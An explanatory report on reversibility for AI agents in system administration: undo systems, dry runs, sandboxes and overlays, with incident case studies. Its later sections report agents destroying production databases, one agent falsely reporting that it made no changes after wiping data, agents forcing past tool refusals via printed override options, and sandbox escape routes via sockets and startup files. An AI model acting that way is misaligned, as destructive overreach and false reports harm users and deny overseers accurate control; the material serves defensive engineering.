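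In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the system added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail. The log grew by 0.45 GB a day for every 1,000 users, so a 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of logs for all 10,000 users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at the busiest load. These delays and storage needs seem modest for a service that can tolerate an interruption. Brown and Patterson did not test whether operators made better decisions with the system, and they explicitly left the problem of unsending email to others.

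In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add undo to commands written by language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read the code beforehand, so the system should act first and let the user accept or undo the result. For actions that cannot be undone, they add "damage confinement", which uses permissions to limit the worst case. In their example of an email assistant, the system can save a copy of a message before deleting it. It cannot undo sending, so a cautious user might let the assistant read mail but not send it.

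GoEx can undo an action in two ways. The first uses a reverse command, which the model writes alongside the original. The system tests the pair in a container, on copied files or on a miniature database that the model also writes. The second uses Git for files and transactions for databases, and the system commits the changes only when the user approves. A transaction guarantees that database changes can be undone until then, but other users may have to wait while it stays open. A reverse command avoids the wait, but it requires trusting the model to write both the command and the test database correctly. If the model makes a mistake about the database, the miniature version may contain the same mistake, and the test will still pass.

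For web services, GoEx keeps a table of reverse calls and records whether each one worked. Patil and colleagues describe this policy as letting the model be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for a calendar entry but not for a production database. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often the model's reverse commands succeed.

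### A sandbox that rolls back failed commands

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) reports measurements of a system that sorts commands into three groups. The system runs harmless commands such as `ls` directly and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the working directory. If the command fails, the system performs a rollback, restoring the directory from the copy. If the command succeeds, the system discards the copy.

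The 100% success rate for rollback comes from only 20 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. They probably provide less evidence than 20 independent attempts would, because the test suite had only ten scenarios, all in one 250 MB project. The model was also tiny by current standards, with about 26 million parameters.

In Yan's tests, installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. These timings don't support the paper's overhead figure of 14.5%. Most of the extra 1.8 seconds was spent copying the files. At the same speed, copying the 300 GB that GitLab lost would take more than half an hour before each command. Storage systems with built-in snapshots and sandboxes that keep an agent's changes in a separate layer avoid most of this copying.

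A more basic limitation is that Yan's system detects failure only from the exit code, a number with which a program reports whether it ran without errors. The misplaced `-delete` runs without errors, so the system would treat the loss of every log as a success and discard the snapshot that could have restored them. Rollback on failure protects against accidents such as half-finished installations. To recover from a wrong command that runs without errors, someone has to keep the snapshot until a person or a separate check has examined the result. Yan also acknowledges that a file snapshot cannot undo a web request, and suggests compensating actions as future work.

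### Classifying actions in advance

Since irreversible actions need more care, a harness would ideally recognise them before they run. To estimate how common they are, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude saw each call in isolation and could not know whether the customer had a backup. Some calls may have been simulations. The figure is therefore a rough count of actions that look irreversible, and it can't be compared with the 40% of public complaints in which users failed to recover everything.

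A written list of rules has the same difficulty. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They drafted the labels with AI help, and then Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. The draft labelled 31 of the sampled tools as fully restorable, while the review used that label for two. Sufi was the only reviewer and also a coauthor, so the comparison doesn't show which labels are right. It does suggest that people need to agree on what counts as reversible, for example whether a change still qualifies if somebody has received a notification about it.

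*Revisable by Design* treats the reversible share of a task as fixed and known before execution begins. That may work for a booking system with a dozen well-understood functions, but it doesn't suit a shell, where the same `mv` or `rm` command can be harmless in one case and impossible to undo in another.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines hand-written rules with a check of the current state. Before a call runs, POLAR searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse gets a score equal to the rule author's confidence in it. For a compensating step, that confidence is multiplied by (1 − loss), where the loss represents something like a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose one step scores 0.95 and another is a cancellation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3. The cancellation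 scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the sequence also scores 0.63, and POLAR blocks the call because that is below its threshold of 0.80.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because customers often request changes that the system can't fully reverse, which a strict gate blocks. The scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, so they reflect the drawbacks of caution better than its benefits.

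The main argument against treating every unfamiliar action as irreversible is that it leads to many approval requests, and people who face constant requests may stop reading them. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats unfamiliar actions this way by default. In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 for a simpler policy based on whether a call reads or writes.

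The default is still sensible because a harness that wrongly treats an action as reversible can permanently destroy data, while one that wrongly treats it as irreversible only makes somebody answer an unnecessary question. Suppose a question takes one minute to answer and a permanent loss would destroy 100 hours of work. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a loss exceeds 1 in 6,000, assuming that the person who answers would catch the error. Few operators know the risk of an unfamiliar command precisely enough to say it is below that threshold.

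Exceptions to the default should be narrow. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with `SELECT`, which normally only reads data, may call a function that changes something. A rule should therefore describe a specific form known to be safe, not just check for dangerous words.

An operator can also change an action from irreversible to restorable by making a copy first. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier labels a private file edit restorable only after the harness confirms that it has saved the earlier version. In their tests, whenever that copy was unavailable, the classifier went back to labeling the edit "irreversible" and the harness withheld it.

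## What does a dry run check, and when does it mislead?

A saved copy helps after a wrong command has run, but a dry run can catch the error beforehand, often with just one extra command-line option. However, the term covers at least five different computations, depending on the tool, and a clean result can mean much less from one than from another.

### Five computations with one name

The simplest kind of dry run lists the objects that a command would act on and skips the writes. The file-copying tool rsync does this with `-n`. `git clean -n` lists the files that Git would delete because nobody has added them to the project. On Debian and Ubuntu, `apt-get -s remove` lists the packages that would be removed, including any that depend on the one the user named. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, `-WhatIf` prints each action a command would take. As with the `find` preview of the log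 files, such a list is valid only for the exact options used. For example, `git clean -nd` is not a preview of `git clean -fdx`, which also deletes files that the project's settings tell Git to ignore, often including a file of local passwords.

HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, describes the tool's dry run in *terraform plan command*. Terraform looks up the current condition of the objects it already manages, compares them with the configuration files, and proposes actions that would make the objects match the files.

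Kubernetes runs software in containers across many machines. Its command `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` sends the server the real request, marked as a trial. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that the server fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the admission controllers, which can reject or alter a request. The server then returns the finished object without storing it. Add-ons such as Knative, which runs web services on Kubernetes, also process the trial request. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends the mode for seeing which defaults Knative would add. With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` only prints the object it would have sent, and the server does not check it.

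For EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, the `DryRun` parameter checks whether the account has permission for the request. If the account has permission, EC2 returns an error named `DryRunOperation` and a message that the request would have succeeded. Suppose an agent is meant to terminate an old test server but has copied the ID of the shop's web server. If the account may terminate both, the dry run gives the same answer for either ID, so it doesn't catch the mistake.

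A database can run the real statement inside a transaction and then cancel it:

`BEGIN; DELETE FROM carts WHERE updated < '2026-01-01'; ROLLBACK;`

The database deletes the old shopping carts, reports how many rows it deleted, and rolls back the deletion. This runs most of the checks and automatic follow-up actions attached to the table, which listing the matching rows would skip. The method requires a statement the database can roll back, so it doesn't work for `ALTER TABLE` in MySQL.

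| Computation | Example | What a clean result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing actions, skipping writes | `rsync -n`, `apt-get -s` | Which files or packages the command selects at that moment | Whether the writes would succeed, for example on a full disk |
| Comparing with a recorded state | `terraform plan` | What Terraform would change, given its records and the configuration | Anything missing from the records, and whether the cloud provider accepts the change |
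| Validating on the server | `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | The server accepts the object in the form it returned | Whether the software starts and works |
| Checking permission | EC2 `DryRun` | The account may make this kind of request | Whether the target is the right one, and what would be lost |
| Executing and rolling back | `BEGIN … ROLLBACK` | The statement runs, and how many rows it affects | Checks that the database postpones until commit, and any effects outside it |

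In every row, somebody still has to compare the result with what the user wanted.

### An rsync preview that exposes a wrong deletion

Suppose a server keeps its backups in `/backup`, with one directory for the shop and another for the company's mail. An agent has to refresh the shop's copy. It should write:

`rsync -a --delete /srv/shop /backup/`

This updates `/backup/shop`, and `--delete` removes files there that no longer exist in `/srv/shop`. The model adds a slash:

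`rsync -a --delete /srv/shop/ /backup/`

According to the rsync manual, a trailing slash on the source means copying the directory's contents instead of the directory by name. So `/backup` itself now has to match the contents of `/srv/shop`, and rsync will delete everything else it finds there, including the mail and the shop's previous backup. Adding `-n` for a dry run and `-i` for one line per change produces output like this:

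```
*deleting   shop/orders.csv
*deleting   shop/
*deleting   mail/2026.mbox
*deleting   mail/
>f+++++++++ orders.csv
```

Refreshing the shop's backup should not touch the mail, so anyone who sees mail in the dry run's list can stop before running the command. A short script can also reject the wrong command, because every path in the correct command's output begins with `shop/`.

The preview is good evidence because rsync's developers say that the itemised output of a dry run should exactly match that of the real run, apart from deliberate trickery and failed system calls, and they treat any other difference as a bug. They also advise a dry run before any use of `--delete`. Bugs do occur, however, and *Triage report (2021-04-22)* (Legovini, 2021) lists a complaint to Ubuntu that rsync did not report deletions when a user combined `--dry-run` with `--remove-source-files`, an option that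 deletes the originals after copying them. Current versions may behave differently, but an operator who depends on that combination should try it on scratch files first.

Even an accurate preview shares the tool's limits. By default, rsync decides whether a file has changed from its size and modification time. If a damaged backup file has the same size and modification time as the original, the dry run lists no change, and the real run leaves the damaged file in place. A dry run that lists no changes therefore doesn't prove that the two copies are identical. The `--checksum` option compares contents, but it has to read every file.

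### An Ansible preview that fails on a correct playbook

Most administrative jobs have several steps, and a preview that skips the first step may get the second one wrong. Ansible is a tool that applies a list of tasks, called a playbook, to one server or many. Here is a playbook with two tasks:

```
- name: Install the web server
  ansible.builtin.apt:
    name: nginx
- name: Set the number of worker processes
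  ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
    path: /etc/nginx/nginx.conf
    regexp: '^worker_processes'
    line: 'worker_processes 4;'
```

Ansible's dry run, called check mode, can fail on a correct playbook. In a real run on a new server, the playbook's first task installs the web server nginx, which creates `nginx.conf`, and the second task changes one line in that file. In check mode, the first task reports that it would install nginx but doesn't install it, so the second task can't find `nginx.conf` and fails with an error that the destination does not exist.

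A person who knows Ansible will recognize this error as a false alarm, but an agent may try to fix it. If the agent creates `nginx.conf` directly on the server, the next preview passes, but the installer may then keep that file instead of supplying its own, and nginx won't start with a nearly empty configuration.

Dependent steps can also make a dangerous playbook look safe, which is worse. Ansible's *Validating tasks* warns that check mode generates no output for tasks whose conditions use the saved results of earlier tasks. Suppose one task runs `find` to list directories of old orders, and the next deletes those directories if the list isn't empty. Ansible can't tell whether an arbitrary shell command changes anything, so check mode skips the `find`. Without the list, the preview doesn't show the deletion, but the real run still deletes the directories.

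Some operations have no preview. In check mode, Ansible modules that don't support it do nothing and report nothing, which someone skimming the output could mistake for a task with nothing to change. Kubernetes handles the same problem more strictly. Its admission controllers can include webhooks, which are checks that run as separate services, and the server cannot know what those services do when they receive a request. *KEP-576*, the Kubernetes design proposal for server-side dry runs, has the server reject a dry-run request unless every relevant webhook has declared that it handles dry runs correctly. Users may find it annoying that one undeclared webhook blocks previews for everything it covers, but for an agent, a missing preview is safer than an incomplete one that looks complete.

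### The state file on the old computer

Terraform uses its state file to find the objects it manages, then looks up their real condition. This seems to protect it against outdated records, but it can't find a database that is missing from the file. The plan will leave that database out even if it is running and full of data.

Grigorev's loss of the DataTalks.Club course platform on 26 February 2026 began with a plan to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Grigorev added that website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. The agent, Claude Code, advised keeping the two apart, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

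Grigorev had also recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. The agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`, and Grigorev didn't check the plan by hand. The plan accurately compared the configuration with an empty record, so it proposed to create a long list of resources that already existed. A plan like this may not look dangerous, because Terraform can't propose to delete objects it has no record of. A rule that stops an agent only when a plan contains deletions would allow it to apply this plan.

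The length of the list made Grigorev suspicious. When asked, the agent explained that Terraform was working as though nothing existed. Grigorev cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicate resources. The agent started finding and deleting them with Amazon's command-line tool, while Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer so that the agent could compare the new resources with the old ones.

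That archive held the old state file, which the agent swapped in without Grigorev noticing. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove things that Terraform had created. Grigorev found this logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and let it run. Terraform destroyed the production database, along with the private network, load balancers and servers around it.

Terraform created the duplicates because the state file was missing, and it later destroyed production because it was using the old state file, which described production accurately enough. A preview before the destroy command would probably have prevented this. HashiCorp's `terraform plan -destroy` lists what a destroy command would remove, and the list would have included the production database. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which means that Terraform did not ask for confirmation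 as it usually does. If Grigorev had taken the agent's advice to keep the setups separate, the new website's state file would never have listed the course platform.

Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. The agent is no longer allowed to run Terraform commands. It generates a plan, which Grigorev reads before typing the commands.

Users can also make a plan stale on purpose with the option `-refresh=false`, which skips the lookup of real objects to save time. HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. An agent trying to speed up a slow plan could easily add this option.

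### What can change before the real run

A preview describes one moment. Imagine an external disk that holds the company's photos at `/mnt/photos`, and a nightly copy:

`rsync -a --delete /mnt/photos/ /backup/photos/`

At noon, an rsync dry run lists three deletions, all correct. Ten minutes later, the source disk disconnects and leaves an empty directory at `/mnt/photos`. Running the same command now deletes the whole backup. rsync turns off deletion if there are read errors in the source, but an empty directory doesn't cause a read error.

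rsync has an option that carries part of the preview over to the real run. With `--max-delete=3`, it skips all further deletions after the third, prints a warning with the number it skipped and exits with an error code. In the case of the missing disk, three files or directories would disappear from the backup and the rest would survive. The limit is crude, since it counts deletions without checking which files they are, but the agent already has the number from the dry run.

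When a system changes between a Terraform dry run and the real run, the usual cause is other people. HashiCorp warns that someone may alter the target system after a developer has made a plan for review, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. Running `terraform apply` after approving the output of `terraform plan` creates a second plan, unless the first was saved to a file and that file is passed to `apply`. Terraform normally shows the second plan and waits for a "yes", but with automatic approval it can run a plan that nobody has read.

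An agent working alone tends to run the real command seconds after the preview, so little can change in between. If a person has to approve the command, approval may not come until the next morning, and the system may have changed by then. Human review is still worthwhile, but the agent should repeat the preview after approval. If the new output differs from what the person approved, the approval no longer applies.

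### Previews that write

Some dry runs change the system. In Ansible, a task marked `check_mode: false` makes its changes even when the user runs the playbook with the dry-run option `--check`. There are legitimate reasons to mark a task this way, such as producing a result that later tasks need in the preview, but a person or agent who adds `--check` to somebody else's playbook may not know the mark is there. In PowerShell, a function that accepts the dry-run option `-WhatIf` can still call an ordinary program such as the copying tool `robocopy`, which doesn't receive the option and copies the files.

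The rolled-back transaction has a trap that agents are especially likely to hit, because they often issue one shell command at a time:

```
psql -c "BEGIN"
psql -c "DELETE FROM carts"
psql -c "ROLLBACK"
```

Each line opens its own connection to PostgreSQL, so the transaction from the first line ends when that line's connection closes. The second line then deletes every cart permanently, and the third produces only a warning that no transaction is in progress. The preview works only if all three statements go through the same connection.

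Kubernetes' developers had to keep server-side dry runs from making real changes, because an admission controller may change something before the server decides whether to accept a request. For example, checking a request against a quota also reduces the remaining quota. The developers changed the built-in controllers so that they are notified when a request is only a trial.

The worst losses from a preview in 2026 involved Prisma, a toolkit that many JavaScript and TypeScript developers use to manage their databases. Developers change the schema through migrations, files of SQL commands that run in order. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a schema and prints the difference, so its name and purpose make it look read-only.

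When one of the two versions is a folder of migrations, Prisma works out the resulting schema by running the migrations in a spare database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes this as a temporary database that Prisma normally creates and deletes by itself. Some hosting companies don't allow that, so their customers have to create a shadow database and supply its address. Prisma empties whatever database is at that address before it runs the migrations. Madden (2026), who leads engineering on the toolkit, confirms in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that it does so without prompting the user.

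*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how `prisma migrate diff` emptied a company's production database in early May. The command compared a folder of migrations with a schema file and ended with the option `--shadow-database-url "$DATABASE_URL"`.

Both sides of this comparison are files, so it didn't require the production database. But `$DATABASE_URL` contained the production address, and Prisma used that database as scratch space, which erased about nine months of records. There were no backups, and Railway replied that it does not restore data lost through a customer's own actions.

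Another customer, yura250292 (2026), reported the same mistake on 22 May in *Production Data Loss*. Prisma had dropped the entire schema, including all its tables, and the only backup was made after the loss. Neither customer mentions an agent, so people may have typed both commands. On 17 July, a third report, *Production PostgreSQL data wiped* (yousefnijim, 2026), described all 37 tables as still in place with the correct structure but no rows. A check that compared only the schema would have found nothing wrong.

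According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project and left it to repair the schema. On 28 July, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, adds that the site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and reviews. Prisma recreated the tables, without their data, from an outdated migrations folder that was missing two of them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

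Antipov's article and *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a security company's account of the same case, both recommend a dry run among their precautions. This is sensible advice in general, but it would have done little here because the destructive command was itself a way of previewing changes. Asking an agent to "show the difference first" could even lead it to run this command.

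Prisma had warned in its documentation against giving both databases the same address, and it has since made that mistake harder to make. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, the toolkit now detects common coding agents and requires explicit confirmation before running `migrate reset`, a command meant to wipe the database. The announcement does not mention `migrate diff`. Version 7 removed the `--shadow-database-url` option from `migrate diff`, but users can still enter a wrong address in the configuration file. Version 8 plans migrations without a shadow database.

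### Can an agent be relied on to add the flag and read the output?

To preview a command, an agent first has to know the right option, which varies between commands. For example, `git push -n` does a dry run, but `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips the project's automatic checks. Current models probably get most of these common commands right because their training data contains many examples. They have less information about a company's internal scripts, where `-n` may do something else or have no effect.

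Tools also report dry-run results inconsistently. EC2 reports a successful dry run as an error. `terraform plan` normally exits with code 0, the usual sign of success, even if the plan would delete a database. With `-detailed-exitcode`, 0 means that there is nothing to change and 2 means that there is, so a harness that treats every code except 0 as a failure will mistake a successful plan with changes for a failure. Sometimes a user doesn't realize that a command was a dry run. Shandelman (2020), in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync*, complained of repeatedly wondering why files had not moved before remembering that the option was on. An agent that makes this mistake with a backup will report that the backup is finished when it never ran.

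The most detailed account of an agent misreading a preview comes from Wisp, which sells a content management system. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (July 2026) describes how Claude Code erased the company's production database through the Prisma mistake. Seconds before the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." It then passed the production address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy and that it had made no changes. A user logged back in 72 seconds after the command, and the system created a new account for them in the emptied database.

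Wisp uses the story in its marketing, but it also gives the command, the agent's logged statements and matching times from two independent records. The statements suggest that the agent misunderstood the command rather than ignored a warning. The agent also gave a false report that would have reassured anyone who relied on it. By contrast, the agent in the 28 July case recognised the damage within minutes. Two cases are too few to show which response is typical.

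Grigorev's agent had a different weakness. It ran `apply` without mentioning the long list of new resources, although when asked, it correctly explained why Terraform was creating them. An agent that can interpret a plan also needs to compare it with what the user expects to see. The output was internally consistent, but Grigorev noticed a problem because he knew that the infrastructure already existed.

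Madden adds that agents often get past a refusal by following the tool's error message. Older versions of Prisma stopped a dangerous command when nobody was present to confirm it, then printed the option that would force it through. In one case Madden describes, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed at production. Madden is promoting a redesigned version of the tool and so has a reason to blame warnings for these losses, but the account is consistent with OpenAI's tests, in which models sometimes looked for a way around a clear barrier.

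These cases show that agents can misread previews, but not how often, and newer models may read them better. Whatever the rate, for commands with a dependable dry run, the harness can add the dry-run option itself, and an ordinary program can check the output against a rule written in advance. For the rsync backup, the rule is that every path begins with `shop/`. For Terraform, the rule might be that the plan deletes nothing and creates no more than five objects, which would have stopped both of the agent's Terraform runs in Grigorev's case if the harness had run the plan first. A rule for Prisma could refuse any shadow database whose address matches production. A person or a second model then has to read only the output that no rule covers.

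A dry run can leak passwords and other secrets even if it changes nothing, because the harness passes its output to the model and may store it in logs. A rollback can't undo such a leak. Ansible's documentation warns that its before-and-after comparison can reveal sensitive information, and playbook authors can turn the comparison off for individual tasks. HashiCorp warns that a saved Terraform plan contains any secrets in readable form, even if Terraform hides them on the screen.

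Running previews from an account that can only read protects more dependably against previews that write. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* concludes that such an account would have prevented the loss it describes, because PostgreSQL would have refused to drop the tables whatever the agent believed about the command. This works for `terraform plan` and rsync previews, which only need to read to list changes. It doesn't work for a rolled-back `DELETE` or a server-side dry run in Kubernetes, because both require the same permissions as the real change, so an agent that can preview these changes can also make them.

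## How does a sandbox contain a command?

An agent that only reads files can use a read-only account, but one that has to change them needs write access. A sandbox runs a single command with only some of the account's permissions. On Linux, the sandbox relies on the kernel, the part of the operating system that every program goes through to open files, start other programs and use the network.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, records the line with which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac:

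`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are directories in the project. The fourth is the user's entire home directory, which the agent included by accident. Suppose the same command runs on a Linux computer where Anna keeps her project in `/home/anna/shop`, and her harness has a sandbox.

### A disk that is mostly read-only

Linux can give a process its own view of the disk. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex builds such a view with Bubblewrap, a small program that starts other programs inside a sandbox. Bubblewrap makes the whole disk visible but read-only, then makes the workspace (the directories where the agent works) writable again.

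In this sandbox, `rm` deletes `tests`, `patches` and `plan`, as it should. It then tries to delete Anna's documents, photos and keys in `/home/anna`, but each deletion fails with a "Read-only file system" error and `rm` moves on to the next file. When it reaches `/home/anna/shop`, which is writable, it deletes the rest of the project. Losing one directory is much better than losing all of them, but Anna could still lose a week of uncommitted work.

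A `find -delete` or a Python script would fail on the same files, because the kernel checks the file regardless of how the command is worded. This is a sandbox's main advantage over filters that search the command's text. Anthropic points out in its Claude Code documentation that the boundary holds even if a command does more than its name suggests.

Bubblewrap is one of several ways to set such limits. macOS has a built-in framework called Seatbelt, which both Codex and Claude Code use. Linux also has Landlock, which lets a process block itself and everything it starts from accessing parts of the disk. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found Codex using Landlock in November 2025, while Vaughan's account from May 2026 describes Bubblewrap as the main mechanism and Landlock as a fallback.

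### Processes, users and system calls

A command can also do harm without touching a file. To stop whatever is using the old directories, the agent might run `pkill -u anna`, which ends every program Anna has open. In a separate process namespace, a command can find and stop only the processes inside the sandbox, so Anna's editor keeps running. Codex also has Bubblewrap kill the sandboxed processes if the harness exits unexpectedly, so a long deletion doesn't continue after the harness crashes.

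A user namespace gives the sandbox its own numbering of accounts. A program can be root, the administrator account, inside the namespace and still have only Anna's permissions on the real disk. Bubblewrap needs a user namespace because Linux normally lets only root change how the disk appears to a program. Ubuntu has restricted these namespaces by default since version 24.04. According to Anthropic, Bubblewrap can't create them there until an administrator adds a security profile for it.

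Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and `rm` deletes files with one called `unlinkat`. The Linux feature seccomp can block chosen system calls. It could block every `unlinkat`, but that would disrupt compilers and package installers, which often delete temporary files. A seccomp filter also receives only the memory address of the path, not the path itself, so it can't allow a command to delete a `tests` directory but stop it from deleting someone's photos.

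Harnesses therefore use seccomp mainly to restrict communication. In one of the Codex modes that Vaughan describes, it blocks direct network calls, so all traffic has to pass through a supervised proxy, a program that forwards requests. Claude Code has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. A command can easily escape a sandbox through these sockets. Docker, the most common container software, takes instructions through one and carries them out with its own permissions, which usually far exceed the command's. On WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, a sandboxed command can start PowerShell on the Windows side through a Unix socket unless the filter is installed.

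### The network

A sandbox also needs to restrict network access, because a read-only disk doesn't stop `ssh shop-server 'rm -rf /var/www'` from deleting files on another machine. OpenAI turns network access off by default in Codex. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command runs in a network namespace with no connection of its own. Its only route out is a proxy that checks each hostname against a list of allowed domains, which is empty by default.

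A sandbox that allows network connections only through a proxy suits programming better than system administration. Tools such as `curl` and `npm` use the proxy and can connect once the user has allowed the host. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. An agent that looks after a remote server over SSH has to run those commands outside the sandbox, without its protection.

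By default, the proxy checks the hostname of an HTTPS request but does not decrypt the request. A cloud tool usually sends requests to list servers and requests to delete them to the same host, so a user who allows listing also allows deletion. In that case, only the cloud account's permissions can allow listing and block deletion.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the keys it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. An agent can also escape by accident. If it "fixes" a shell startup file, every terminal the user opens later runs the change with full permissions. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to some files even inside the workspace, including shell startup files, Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) and its own settings.

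### Catching a deletion instead of refusing it

A read-only disk blocks wrong deletions outside the workspace, but it also blocks correct ones. An overlay lets both appear to succeed by putting an empty writable layer on top of the real files. Everything a command creates or changes goes into that layer, and when a command deletes a file, the overlay adds a marker that hides it. Under an overlay, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` runs without errors and Anna's home directory looks empty from inside the sandbox, but the real one is unchanged.

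The command-line tool `try` applies this method to one command at a time on Linux. If Anna types `try` before her command, the tool runs the command over an overlay, lists the files that the command added, changed or deleted, and lets her choose whether to apply the changes. The list would include nearly every file she owns, so she would choose not to apply them.

Unlike most dry runs, `try` executes the command, so a later step can use the result of an earlier one. Ansible's check mode couldn't do this, which is why it failed on the missing `nginx.conf`. If Anna accepts the changes, `try` applies the ones it has stored instead of running the command again, so she can't change an option by retyping it. But an overlay holds back only changes to files. If the command also sends an email or a request to a cloud service, that goes out before Anna sees the list of changes.

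*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) considers overlays for a shell in which the user types ordinary language and a model writes the commands. It rejects them as the main way to undo changes because other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, and after that the user can no longer undo them. Uncommitted layers also pile up, and Linux may have to search through all of them to find a file. Changes to special files under `/proc` and `/sys`, which control the running kernel, don't take effect in an overlay.

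NaSh reverses the arrangement by letting each command change the real files directly and saving the old versions in a separate layer for that command, called an "inverse overlay". Together, the layers form an undo log. The system aborts a command by copying its old versions back and commits it by deleting them. Suppose an agent deletes last spring's log files on Monday and edits the web server's configuration on Tuesday. If the accountant asks for the logs on Thursday, the owner can abort Monday's command and keep Tuesday's, or restore only a few of the files. A long history doesn't slow anything down, because no program has to read through the old layers.

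An inverse overlay doesn't prevent an outage, because removing a file still affects the programs that need it. If the agent empties the shop's live directory, the shop goes down until somebody aborts the command. Undoing commands out of order can also leave a system inconsistent. In the paper's example, one command installs a package and a later one installs another that depends on it. Undoing only the first command leaves the package manager with a false record.

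Disk space is the only limit on the history, which is a problem for the common job of freeing disk space. The shop's agent deleted old logs because the disk was 96% full. If the undo layer is on the same disk, the deletion frees no space until the user commits it, and after that the logs can't be restored. The same is true of a plain overlay. Either the operator stores the old versions on another disk, or somebody has to decide fairly quickly that the deletion was right.

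NaSh blocks effects other than file changes by default. It runs commands in separate network, user and process namespaces, which the user can open for chosen commands. This permission is coarse, since a command can make either any web request or none. NaSh is a proposed design, so its usefulness in daily work is not yet known.

Zhong and colleagues note that renaming a file in an ordinary overlay usually copies its contents into the upper layer, which is slow for a large file. Their file system, YoloFS, stores the contents separately from the names, so a rename copies nothing. It also keeps a journal that marks where each command ended, which the agent can use to go back to an earlier state. Only the user can commit the agent's changes to the real files.

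### Sandbox, container or virtual machine

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt restrict a command that runs directly on the host. A container gives the command its own files, including system directories, but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. The startup times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Environment | What it shares with the host | Time to start | Administrative work it can't host |
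|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, the installed software and usually most of the disk, for reading | Milliseconds | Installing system packages, editing `/etc`, restarting services |
| Container | The kernel and any directories the operator connects | About a second, if its files are already on the machine | Upgrading the kernel, loading drivers, testing a reboot |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and anything the operator connects | Seconds to a minute, or less for stripped-down "microVMs" | Work on the physical machine itself |

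An operating-system sandbox starts fast enough for a harness to build a new one for every command. In a container, Anna's line deletes the container's home directory, which she can rebuild in seconds from the image, the template the container started from. It also deletes the project if she has given the container write access to the project directory, as developers normally do so that the agent's work is saved to the real disk.

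Anthropic describes a virtual machine as the strongest separation, and OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends such isolated machines for code that agents write. The virtual machine's separate kernel matters most against an attacker who has found a flaw in the host's kernel. For honest errors, such as a misplaced `~/`, the directories and passwords the operator has put inside the machine matter more, because these errors don't exploit a kernel flaw. A virtual machine is still the best choice for some administrative jobs, because an agent can try a kernel upgrade or a new firewall rule there, reboot, and see whether the system comes back.

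Containers and virtual machines can also enclose the whole harness, including the parts that Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves out. That sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools, its hooks and the MCP servers it starts on the machine all run outside it. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended work.

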